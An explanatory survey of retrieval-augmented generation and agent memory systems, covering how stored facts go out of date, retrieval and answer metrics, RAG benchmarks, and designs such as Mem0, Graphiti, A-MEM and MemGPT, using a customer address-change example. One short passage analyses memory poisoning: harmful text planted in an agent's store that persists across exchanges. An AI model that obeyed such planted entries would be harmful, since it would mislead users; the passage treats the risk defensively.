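Software could not reliably catch the conflict when Thursday's message arrives by measuring how similar the two messages are, because no similarity threshold reliably separates a fact's replacement from its repetition. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.81, and statements that merely reworded it averaged 0.80. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence.

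A better encoder or a reranker would not remove the difficulty, because both score one chunk at a time against the question. Whether Monday's address is current depends on Thursday's message, which is in a different chunk, and nothing in Monday's message indicates that a later one exists. To find the current address, some step has to compare the candidate chunks with each other or use information from outside their text.

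The simplest such step sorts the best matches by date. In Murshed's tests on facts that had changed over the years, sorting the top two matches this way put the current fact first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But the top five matches still included both the old and current versions for 97% of questions. Sorting by date can also promote the wrong message. If the customer writes on Friday morning to have a gift sent to a sister's address, the sister's address becomes the newest in the log, but the lamp shouldn't go there.

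Another step multiplies each similarity score by a freshness weight that shrinks with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a patient's record where an old and a current cancer treatment both score 0.8 for similarity. Treatments have a shelf life of 98 days, so the current one, which is ten days old, gets a weight of 0.90 and a final score of 0.72. A genetic test result has a shelf life of over ten years, so its weight barely drops. The weighting works when the old fact is much older than the new one. On Friday, Monday's address is four days old and Thursday's is one day old, so a shelf life of 98 days would give them weights of about 0.96 and 0.99. If Monday's wording matched the search slightly better, say 0.83 against 0.80, Mill Lane would come first again.

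The third remedy is a filter that hides replaced facts. Yadav's system stores clean statements as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "this customer, delivery address, 8 Harbour Road". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system records an end date for the old row and keeps it out of ordinary searches. The filter works during retrieval and is compatible with a stateless pipeline, but it relies on software having detected and recorded on Thursday that one address replaced the other. Plain RAG has no such step. An editor can mark replaced facts in a document collection, but for a log of conversations somebody has to build software that does this.

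### Searching repeatedly within one task

A single search cannot answer some questions, however well it ranks the results. To answer "Does the warranty on the lamp I bought last spring cover the dimmer?", a system must find out which lamp the customer bought before it can look up the warranty. Early systems for such questions searched again at fixed intervals, such as after a set number of words of the answer. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search and what to search for.

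Mishra and colleagues describe this as the usual agent loop with a limit on the number of steps. The loop uses a working memory M, which at first contains only the user's question. At each step the model can search with a query it writes, reason, call another tool, or stop, and the software adds the result to M. When the model stops, it writes the answer from M. For the warranty question, the first search returns the order, which puts the lamp's model name in M, and the second search uses that name.

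A second search could help the shipping agent too. If its first search returned only Monday's message, it might then search for "moved" or "new address" and find Thursday's. But it would have to suspect that the address had changed, and nothing in Monday's message suggests this.

Mishra and colleagues list "state persistence" among the necessary properties of agentic RAG, but they mean that M lasts from one step of the loop to the next. When the task ends, the software discards M unless a separate step saves it. In *StateRAG* (2026), components propose updates to this temporary state, and a controller checks each proposal and keeps the previous state if it rejects one. The final reader receives only the question and the selected evidence. Such a system keeps state within a task but still treats each task independently, so if two parcels go to the same customer on Friday, the agent works out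 the new address twice. The whole loop is a more elaborate function of the same q and C, so it passes the shuffling test.

### What a system gains by keeping nothing

When every answer depends only on the question and the store, the shop can reproduce the conditions of any past answer by recording the question, the version of the store, and the encoder and language model used. Ning ran every search twice and got the same documents in the same order both times. The choice of encoder strongly affects which documents are retrieved. In Wang and Tallent's comparison of three encoders on identical documents, any two agreed on only 43% to 54% of the top 50 results.

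The wording of the answer will still vary, for the reasons Ning measured, but a cache removes that variation. Software can save an answer under the question and the store's version number, then return it to the next person who asks the same question. The version number is necessary because changing the store can change the answer. When Ning enlarged the searchable collection from one part to seven, the meaning of the answers changed 21.1% of the time, about twice the rate for repeated runs on an unchanged collection. The share of correct answers moved by only 1.5 points, so average accuracy would not have revealed the change. For 40 of the 400 questions, the model consistently gave one answer before the change and a different one afterward.

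Answering each query on its own also keeps errors from building up. If the model misreads the policy, the mistake harms one customer, and the next answer starts again from the policy. Agents that write to their stores can lose this protection. Ye and colleagues read the notes that ReasoningBank had written and found repeated advice to use a site's API, although the agent could only operate a browser. In one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three identical runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with it, which fits their explanation that early chance differences carry over into later tasks.

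Someone can also put harmful text in the store on purpose. Xu, Dai and Zhang, whose paper the rest of this section examines, give a simplified formula for this risk. If each exchange with outside content has a probability p of leaving a harmful entry in the store, and nobody detects or deletes such entries, the chance of at least one after N exchanges is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% after a thousand exchanges. A pipeline that never writes to its store has a p of zero for its own queries, but it has no protection against a harmful document that arrives some other way, for example if the shop indexes customer reviews.

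Access rules are also simpler to enforce. The software can check who is asking and remove every passage that person may not read before searching. If the shop withdraws an employee's access at noon, a search at 12:01 reflects the change. Stored memories complicate this because a summary can combine text from sources with different rules, and Ding and colleagues warn that private memory can leak between users when a system doesn't enforce who each item is for. Cached answers carry a similar risk, since one written for a manager may contain facts a customer shouldn't see.

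### The argument that lookup is not memory

In April 2026, Xu, Dai and Zhang made a broader objection in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. Software can change what a language model outputs by changing either its weights or the text in its context window. RAG, saved notes and stored skills change only the text and leave the weights as they were, so the agent "recorded the experience and retrieved it; it did not learn from it". They compare the agent to a person with a diary, who benefits from a lesson only after opening the diary at the right page, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They call an agent that only collects notes a frozen novice. The objection applies equally to agents that write and revise their own memories, even though those agents fail the shuffling test.

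Their central argument is a calculation about new combinations. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each task asks for the correct result of combining two, which makes N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. An agent has n solved pairs in its store. It answers those correctly by looking them up. For any other pair the model sees a few solved examples and gets the answer right with a probability of at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most n/N + (1 − n/N)a, and to reach a target accuracy T it needs

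$$n\ \ge\ \frac{T-a}{1-a}\,N$$

Suppose the shop decides returns by looking up past cases, and 100 circumstances matter, such as a gift, a sale item or a damaged box. These circumstances form 4,950 pairs. If the model judges unfamiliar pairs correctly 60% of the time and the shop wants 90%, the shop needs about 3,700 solved cases, each covering a different pair. With 1,000 circumstances, it needs about 375,000. If a model learned the underlying rule through training, the number of examples it needed would depend on how complicated the rule was, and could be far smaller for a simple rule.

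The algebra is sound, but its premises are disputed. The most important premise is that a stays below the target however good the examples are. If a reaches 0.9 in the shop's case, no stored cases are required. Xu and colleagues accept this, and grant that longer context windows and better-chosen examples can raise a, that a model can infer a rule from examples in its prompt, and that a plain-language rule in the context window can generalize perfectly. The shop could write one sentence saying which circumstance takes priority, and retrieval would then supply that rule instead of cases resembling the question. In their abstract, they claim that no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome the ceiling, which is stronger than the theorem supports.

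The comparison also depends on training finding the rule. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) mostly changes how a model accesses facts it already has. They write that continually updating the largest models in a reliable way remains an unsolved problem.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* presents the opposing view, that searching a complete, growing log is enough. Its system saves every message unaltered with its time, searches the log as plain RAG searches documents, and leaves the model reading the results to work out what is current. In one experiment, models received all the relevant messages in date order and answered questions about how one change affected other facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% correctly, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, answered under 2%. So a capable model can often reconstruct the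 current state from raw records. But when DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only the messages that the search returned, it answered under 4% correctly. Log retrieval is enough when the search returns every message that matters. That is reasonable to expect when an answer depends on two messages about an address, but much less so when it depends on a chain of consequences.

The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The log's defenders tested questions about past conversations, which Xu and colleagues would count as lookup. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that a shipping agent can find Harbour Road, since reading an address involves no new combination of concepts. If the two sides disagree, it is over whether an agent gets better at its work by accumulating records, and the evidence on that is thin. Ye and colleagues found small and fragile gains from written lessons, which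 fits the idea that an agent with frozen weights stays a novice, but their experiments included no agent with updated weights for comparison.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test their claim about performance. Agents built on the same model would work through many sessions in which each concept appears only by itself, then face tasks that combine concepts. One agent would retrieve past episodes, another would retrieve written rules, a third would update its weights, and a fourth would combine these approaches, all with the same data and computing budget. They have not run such a comparison on a leading model. They say their claim would be false in any field where a system with fixed weights consistently kept up.

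## Measuring retrieval and grounded answers

A system that handles each query independently is easy to test. The tester keeps the documents fixed, writes a list of questions, scores each answer separately and averages the scores. Testers usually score the search separately from the finished answer, since a wrong answer can come from a mistake in the search or in generating the answer.

### Scoring the search

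To score a search, someone must first decide which chunks are relevant to each question. Suppose the shop's staff mark three chunks as relevant to the question about the opened lamp: the clause on opened goods, the exception for light fittings and the instructions for returning a parcel. The software returns five chunks. The clause is at rank 2, the instructions are at rank 4, and the exception is missing.

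Recall at k is the share of all relevant chunks that appear in the first k results, here 2/3, or 0.67. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant, here 2/5, or 0.4. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant chunk, here 1/2, or 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of this value over all questions.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes account of every position. Each result has a relevance value rel, which is 1 for a relevant chunk and 0 for any other, and the formula reduces that value as the rank i increases:

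$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

The chunk at rank 2 contributes 1/log₂3 = 0.631 and the one at rank 4 contributes 1/log₂5 = 0.431, for a total of 1.062. The best possible list has the three relevant chunks at the top and scores 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so the nDCG is 1.062/2.131, or about 0.50. If the software swapped its first two results, recall and precision would stay the same, but the reciprocal rank would rise to 1 and the nDCG to 0.67.

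For RAG, recall usually matters most. The reader gets all five chunks and can skip an irrelevant one, but it can't use the exception for light fittings if the search never found it.

Recall is also the hardest of these figures to measure, because nobody can read millions of documents for every question. In large tests, assessors judge only passages that some competing system returned. Testers usually count everything else as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for a good passage that no earlier system found.

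Retrieval with low recall can still find nearly all the key facts, because documents in a large collection repeat many of the same facts. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) submitted about 57 documents per question to a contest described below. These made up only 12% of the relevant documents, yet they scored 0.91 out of 1 for coverage of the key facts.

### Scoring the answer

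Answer correctness measures how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. For a short answer, software can check for an exact match, or a model grader (a language model used to mark answers) can judge whether the meaning is the same. For a long answer, testers list the key facts, called nuggets, and a person or a model grader counts how many the answer contains.

Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved text supports, whether or not they are true. A grader splits the answer into statements and checks each against the passages in the prompt. If a shop's policy page is out of date and still gives 30 days for returns, the answer "30 days" is faithful but wrong. If the model gives the right period from its training instead, the answer is unfaithful even though it is correct. Testers need to score both faithfulness and correctness to tell a bad document from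 a model that ignores its documents.

Citation support is narrower, because the grader checks each sentence only against the passages it cites. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision averages these scores over the citations, and weighted recall averages them over the sentences. Suppose the shop's answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that fully supports it, the second has one that partly supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

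A developer can raise citation precision without improving the answer. Irankhah and colleagues had a model delete the citations it judged unsupported, and in their own tests precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the statements had no citation left.

Correct refusal means saying that the documents don't contain the answer when they don't. To measure it, testers include questions that the documents can't answer and count the refusals. They also have to count refusals on answerable questions, since a system that always refuses would otherwise get a perfect score.

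People can mark any of these, but they are slow and expensive. Upadhyay and colleagues had both people and a model grader mark citation support for the same answers. The model gave higher scores, such as 0.95 for the best system where people gave 0.84, but it ranked the systems in much the same order. Farzi et al. (2026) provide a benchmark for such graders, and a later section covers how far to trust them.

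### BEIR and MTEB

BEIR, from 2021, is a set of search collections from different fields, including the seven on which Chauhan and Agarwal compared ways of merging results. Each collection has fixed documents, questions and relevance labels. The tester varies the search method and usually reports nDCG over the first ten results. BEIR is meant for encoders that have not been trained on the collections.

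MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, extends this to other uses of embeddings, such as sorting texts into categories or grouping similar ones. It fixes the datasets, the types of task and the measure for each type, so scores for different encoders are comparable, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains. The second English version has 41 datasets across seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). A multilingual extension covers more than 250 languages. The headline score averages over all the types of task, so the retrieval scores are a better guide for a developer choosing an encoder for RAG.

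Public test sets become less reliable over time. Developers train encoders on large parts of the web, and *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) warns that the training text can include the test questions and documents. RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, counters this by using both public and private datasets. If an encoder does much better on the public datasets, its training text probably included them or its developers tuned it to them.

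*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares scores on original test sets with scores on harder versions. One encoder's score for sorting bank customers' questions by topic fell from 92.0 to 79.6. Leaked test data may explain part of such a drop, but the harder versions would lower scores even without a leak.

### KILT, RGB and CRAG

KILT, from 2021, was an early attempt at a common test for whole systems. It matched datasets for fact checking, question answering and dialogue to a single copy of Wikipedia, so that one index would work for all of them. One of its scores gave credit for a correct answer only if the system had also found the right page.

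In RGB, a 2023 benchmark, testers supply the passages and vary their contents, so the result depends only on the reader model. Ding and colleagues list the four abilities it covers: ignoring irrelevant passages, refusing when no passage has the answer, combining facts from several passages, and coping with passages that contain false statements. When a passage is false, a model scores well if it notices the error from its own knowledge. The shop's model should do nearly the opposite and follow the policy page even when other shops have different rules, so a high score on that part of RGB is not a reason for the shop to choose a model.

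CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, came out in 2024 with 4,409 questions. Each comes with stored web pages, and systems can also query simulated databases. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right, 25 wrong and refuses 15 averages 0.35. A more cautious one with 50 right, 5 wrong and 45 refusals averages 0.45. Some questions concern facts that change within days or even seconds, but each question has a fixed date and its pages are already stored, so nothing changes during the test.

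### The TREC RAG track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a RAG track in 2024. The 2025 track reused the previous year's collection of 10,960,555 web documents, according to TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2025 RAG Corpus*. The organizers set 105 questions, each a few sentences long, and limited answers to 400 words. In one task, participants wrote answers from passages the organizers had already retrieved, which tested answer generation alone. In another, participants retrieved the passages with their own search systems.

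NIST's assessors judged search results for 22 of the questions, grading each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the question it covered. Over the first 30 results, the best system reached an nDCG of 0.69 and plain BM25 reached 0.35. Better search didn't lead directly to better answers. A model graded answers against fact lists that people had edited. The best system using its own search covered 50% of the vital facts, those a good answer must include, and the best one using the organizers' passages covered 48%.

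The answers that covered the most facts often didn't have the best citations. The table shows how human assessors scored four systems. "Facts covered" is the share of vital facts that an answer fully stated, measured on 22 questions. "Citation support" is the weighted precision defined above, measured on 17 questions by checking only the first citation in each sentence.

| System | Facts covered | Citation support |
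|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Kun-Third covered the most facts of the 20 systems that people marked this way, and no-llm-refined covered the fewest but had the best citation support. A system can score well on support and badly on coverage because a sentence copied from a passage is fully supported by it, even if it doesn't answer the question. A team that tested only citation support could therefore choose a system that rarely answers the question.

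In the much larger 2026 edition, participants searched more than 550 million documents, answered 119 questions and could write up to 1,024 words. The organizers dropped the task that supplied the passages, so it is now harder to tell whether an error came from retrieval or from the model that wrote the answer. Scores from the two years aren't comparable, because the documents, the length limit and the graders all changed.

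The official results cover 42 questions in two batches. For the second batch of 25, the organizers scored every answer against two lists of key facts, one written by people and one generated by a model. The same model grader checked each answer for the facts on both lists. The median system covered 49% of the vital facts on the human list and 16% on the generated one. The answers and the grader were the same, so the difference came entirely from the lists. A coverage score therefore means little unless readers know whether people or a model wrote the list.

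Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report a case where people preferred the system that covered fewer of the vital facts. NIST's assessors compared answers side by side from two of the team's systems, one built on an open-weight model (whose weights anyone can download) and one on a proprietary model. In the first batch, the proprietary system covered 89% of the vital facts and the open one 85%, but the assessors preferred the open one on 13 of 17 questions. The open system's answers were shorter, easier to read and cheaper, at about $0.52 each against $2.82. Zendel and colleagues found no link between readability and preference question by question, so the reason for the preference is unclear. In the second batch, the assessors began listing the key facts before comparing answers. They leaned toward the proprietary system, though the difference could be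 due to chance.

Scoring retrieval and writing separately helps to locate a failure. The documents that Irankhah and colleagues submitted scored 0.91 for key facts. Their answers, scored on the same number of questions against fact lists written by people, covered only 46% of the vital facts. The writing step used a slightly different selection of documents, so the figures aren't an exact before and after, but most of the loss clearly happened after the search. The researchers blame a method that picked sentences one at a time without planning the answer.

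Sometimes the cause of a low score is visible only in the system's log. On one question, the open-weight system of Zendel and colleagues scored zero for coverage and lost all eight comparisons with other answers. It had searched 12 times and written a 922-word draft. A reviewing step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the whole answer. For systems of this kind, Mishra and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole sequence of searches and reasoning steps, not just the final answer.

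### What a fixed store hides

In all of these tests, the store is complete before the first question and doesn't change during the test. Ding and colleagues conclude in their survey that RAG benchmarks score retrieval against a fixed corpus, and that none of them scores a lasting write, an update, a deletion that has to reach every copy, or a rule about who may read what. They don't fault the benchmarks, which were built to measure something else, but they call it a category error to read a RAG score as a score for managing memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews document indexing methods and finds that they have the same limit, because every one assumes a corpus fixed before the first query.

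The two addresses in the shop example show why the usual measures need adjusting for memory that changes. Suppose a tester asks for the customer's delivery address and labels every message about that address as relevant. A search that returns Monday's message first and Thursday's second then scores 1 on recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG, even though the top result gives the old address, Mill Lane. If the tester labels only Thursday's message as relevant, the reciprocal rank falls to 0.5 and the nDCG to 0.63, which is fairer. But that label is right only from Thursday onward, since Monday's message was the correct result on Wednesday. The label and the question therefore both need dates, which a benchmark with a fixed store usually lacks.

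Recall and precision are a worse fit for deletion. If the customer asks the shop to erase the old address and the software leaves a copy in the index, recall doesn't fall, because it counts only what the search should find. Precision counts the leftover message like any other irrelevant chunk. To detect the failure, a tester has to delete something during the test and then search for it.

These tests also can't distinguish a system that saves what customers tell it from one that discards everything, because the tests give it nothing worth saving. Averaging scores over independent questions hides any decline as the system's store fills up, which the shuffling test might catch. The tests involve only one system reading one index, so they can't check whether a second agent still holds an older address. The output is always text, so the tests don't show whether the agent would print the right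 label.

### Benchmarks with a changing corpus

Several groups have built RAG tests in which the documents change. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. They searched the documentation and code of ten related projects as it stood in October 2024 and again in October 2025. In that year LangChain's own collection shrank by 67%, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%.

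The questions remained answerable from the 2025 collection. It still supported all but one of the 640 key facts needed for the answers, often because another project had taken over the material. The ranking of 14 search methods by recall over the first 50 results also barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.978, meaning that only one of the 91 pairs of methods changed places. When the methods were ranked by the share of key facts found in the first 20 results, τ was 0.692, meaning that 14 pairs changed places. Keyword search lost the most on that measure, dropping from 0.58 to 0.49.

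So anyone choosing an encoder can probably rely on a year-old ranking. The result is less informative about outdated facts, because Kuissi and colleagues searched each year's collection separately, as Lewis and colleagues did with their two copies of Wikipedia, so no index held both the old documentation and the new. They also took the key facts from the original answers and counted a passage as relevant if it supported one of them, even if programmers had since found a better way to do the job.

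*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for regularly rebuilding a benchmark from fresh Russian news, with a model generating new questions each time. The main purpose is to keep test questions out of training data. The documents stay fixed within each version.

*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) comes closer to testing a growing store. The testers start with 384 documents from 2020 to 2023, ask a set of questions, then add 96 documents from 2024 to the same collection. They repeat the old questions to see whether the new text disturbs the answers, then ask new questions about the added documents. Old and new text now share one index, like the two addresses in the shop's log. But the testers only add documents, and they make every change themselves, so the system never has to decide what to save or which version to retire.

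## Giving the system a memory it can write to

A memory system has to make the decisions that RAG benchmarks leave to the tester, such as what to save and which version of a fact to retire. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes an agent with such a system in two formulas, which extend the earlier pair for a store that changes with use. At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a customer's message, and chooses an action a:

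$$a_t=\pi\big(x_t,\,R(M_t,x_t),\,g_t\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=U(M_t,\,x_t,\,a_t,\,o_t,\,r_t)$$

Here π is the language model with its instructions, M is the memory, R reads from it, and g is the agent's current goals. After the action, U updates the memory using the input, the action, its result o, and any signal r of success or failure.

The formulas contain three operations. Writing adds items to the store, managing changes items already there, and reading copies stored items into the context window. U does both the writing and the managing. Du stresses that U should merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete items as well as append them.

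Systems mostly read from memory using the search methods described earlier, but the latest message is often a poor query. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago, which hardly resembles the question. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the question first, or add the agent's current goal to the search.

Designs differ mainly in what they write and how they manage it. The rest of this section applies each design to the shop example, in which the address is 12 Mill Lane on Monday and 8 Harbour Road on Thursday, and the shipping agent asks its question on Friday. It assumes that both agents use the same memory store.

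### A rolling summary

The simplest memory is a summary that the model keeps rewriting. When the conversation grows too long, the software gives the model the old summary and the oldest messages, asks for a new summary, and then drops those messages.

On Monday the summary might read "Customer ordered a lamp for delivery to 12 Mill Lane." On Thursday the model rewrites it as "Customer ordered a lamp, has moved, and wants it sent to 8 Harbour Road." On Friday the shipping agent has this sentence in its context window, so it doesn't need to search. The new summary leaves out the old address, the dates and the customer's own words. The model could also have written "Customer ordered a lamp and updated the delivery details", which is accurate but doesn't include the address needed for the label.

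Each rewrite can lose details. Du calls the cumulative effect summarization drift and gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day. After a week, those exchanges have gone through at least three rounds of summarizing, and an instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may have disappeared. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 73% chance of surviving three rounds and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Rare details are the most likely to be lost, even when they matter most. For any agent that runs for more than a few sessions, Du recommends also keeping the raw records in an outside store.

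### Extracted facts

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores separate facts instead of one summary. The system calls a model twice. In the first call, the model reads the two newest messages, ten earlier ones and a summary of the whole conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping from the newest two. The summary and earlier messages help it work out what words like "there" refer to.

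For each fact, the software then finds the ten most similar stored memories by embedding search. A second call compares them with the new fact and chooses an operation:

- ADD stores the fact as a new memory if the store has no equivalent.
- UPDATE adds the new detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

On Monday the model adds "Delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." On Thursday the first call extracts the Harbour Road address, and the search finds Monday's memory. The model should detect the contradiction and delete Mill Lane. DELETE only removes a memory, so the system also has to add Harbour Road, or the shop will have no address. If this works, the shipping agent gets one short, current sentence on Friday, but the shop no longer has the old address or any record that it changed.

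Whether the stored address is correct depends on which operation the model chooses. If it chooses only ADD, the store holds two addresses and nothing shows which is current. If it chooses UPDATE, it might write that the customer has two addresses. A later section covers an audit of these decisions.

In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the second call. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version makes one call and only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts, so an agent can understand a reference to "your old neighborhood". According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, the median time to extract memories fell from about two seconds to about one.

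With this version, the Friday search can return both addresses again. According to the guide, the search will rank current information higher by combining meaning, keywords, names and time. As shown earlier, similarity alone can't do this, so the result depends on the time signal and on how the model worded the new fact. "Customer moved from 12 Mill Lane to 8 Harbour Road" is enough to identify the current address, unlike "Customer wants delivery to 8 Harbour Road". The store also keeps growing, and Mem0 suggests expiry dates or periodic cleanup for customers with a size limit.

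### A graph whose facts have dates

A knowledge graph stores people, places and things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph version of their system, in which a model marks an outdated relation as invalid instead of removing it.

Zep, a commercial memory service, and Graphiti, its open-source graph engine, extend this idea. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three layers: the raw messages, the entities and facts that a model extracts from them, and summaries of clusters of related entities. Each fact has four timestamps. Two record when the fact was true in the world, and two record when the database added it and stopped treating it as current. Researchers call this design bi-temporal.

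Suppose the customer mentions on Thursday that the move was on Tuesday. If the model gets everything right, the graph then contains:

| Delivery address | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mill Lane | Monday | Tuesday | Monday | Thursday |
| 8 Harbour Road | Tuesday | | Thursday | |

The shop can now look up both where the customer lived on Wednesday and which address its records gave that day. The customer lived at Harbour Road, but the records still gave Mill Lane, which would explain why a driver went there. A single date on each memory would not be enough to answer both questions. *Time and Space* (2026) also distinguishes a timestamp, which belongs to the memory, from a validity interval, which belongs to the fact.

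The old address is still in the graph on Friday because Graphiti marks a contradicted fact as no longer valid instead of overwriting it (*Graph-based Agent Memory*, 2026). But the original wording can get lost. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that a Graphiti search returns short sentences generated from the edges, not the original text. If the customer wrote "8 Harbour Road, but leave it next door if I'm out", the extracted fact may contain only the address. The full message is still in the raw layer, but the shipping agent won't see it unless it looks there.

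The dates help only if the reading step uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves. If retrieval ignores time, both addresses could reach the shipping agent, which would have to compare the dates itself. The writing step can also go wrong if the model labels Monday's relation "delivery address" and Thursday's "lives at", because the two facts then don't appear to conflict and both stay marked as valid.

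### Notes that link to each other

*A-MEM* (2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping small paper notes with cross-references. Each memory is a note with the text, a description written by the model, keywords, tags and links to related notes. When the system adds a note, the model may revise related older notes.

The paper describes three steps that use a model, but the published code makes only two model calls per memory, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). The first analyzes the new text to build the note. The second decides which notes to link the new note to and whether to rewrite the descriptions and tags of its neighbors, but it has no action for deleting or retiring a note.

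On Monday the model writes a note containing the Mill Lane message and a description such as "delivery address for the lamp order". On Thursday it writes a second note, links the two and, if it detects the change of address, updates the first description to "former delivery address". On Friday the software searches by embedding and follows the links, without calling a model, so it can retrieve Thursday's note even if the search finds only Monday's.

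The message texts are kept, but the first description of Monday's note is lost. If the model doesn't rewrite that description, the shipping agent gets two linked notes that both look current. But when the model rewrites descriptions, a wrong guess in one new note can change the correct descriptions of several older notes.

### Paging between the window and storage

A computer's operating system moves data between fast working memory and a slower disk, so that programs can use more data than fits in working memory. *MemGPT* (2023) applied this to language models, with the context window as the fast memory. Du lists its tiers as a main memory inside the window, a searchable database of past messages, and an archive indexed by embeddings. The model itself moves text between them by calling functions, for example to append a line to the main memory or search the archive. The project is now called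 Letta.

On Monday the model might add "Delivery address: 12 Mill Lane" to the part of its memory that it always sees. When the address changes on Thursday, the model should edit that line. If it adds a second line instead, the shipping agent sees both addresses on Friday and has only their order to show which is current. If the model saved nothing on either day, both messages are still in the database, but the shipping agent has to decide to search for them. A bad edit does the shop less harm than it would with a rolling summary, because the original messages can be recovered.

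Du notes that this design works only as well as the model follows instructions and the prompt describes the functions. Its performance also depends on the settings. *AMA-Bench* (2026) put the full text of each past task into MemGPT's archive and let the model search it when a question came. The testers allowed at most five steps in a row, to prevent endless loops, and cut off results at 8,000 characters. Under these limits, the model cannot reach a fact that takes six searches to find, even if the archive contains it.

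### Files that the agent keeps

The large laboratories' current products mostly store memory as text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a Claude model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder. The model requests each operation, and the developer's software carries it out. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context window may be reset at any moment. The model reads the list of file names and opens the files that seem relevant, so the names matter a great deal.

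On Monday the shop's agent creates a file for the customer with the line "Delivery address: 12 Mill Lane." On Thursday it replaces the address with the new one using a text-replacement command, so on Friday the shipping agent reads only the correct address. The command fails if the old text occurs more than once in the file, and the error message lists the lines where it occurs, which also exposes duplicates. But the command edits one file at a time, so a copy of the old address in a separate file of order notes stays unchanged.

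Anthropic's hosted service for agents prevents part of this loss. *Using agent memory* describes how each change to a file creates a new version and leaves earlier versions unaltered. The service keeps versions for 30 days, and recent ones for longer if the file seldom changes. The shipping agent sees only Harbour Road, but the shop's staff can still look up Mill Lane during a dispute or copy an old version back. They can also erase an old version's content while keeping the record of who changed it and when.

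In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model saves what it judges would be useful in a later conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the model skips anything it can work out from the code. An index file has one line per memory, and each session begins with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever is less. The model opens the longer files behind the index when it needs them. If the index gets too long, the software prompts the model to shorten it, partly by merging or dropping stale entries. Memories about a shop's thousands of customers would overflow one such index, so the shop would need a separate folder for each customer.

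Anthropic's *Dreams*, about a feature in research preview, describes how agents that save notes while they work tend to fill their memory stores with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. The feature runs a background job that reads the store together with past transcripts and writes a new, cleaned store with the latest value of each fact. The job leaves the original unchanged, so people can compare the two before switching.

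Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes all its automatic notes in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, to avoid summarizing unfinished work, and it may skip a round if the user is close to a usage limit. Waiting delays updates to the memory. If the shop's memory worked this way and Thursday's conversation was still open on Friday morning, the shipping agent would read Mill Lane.

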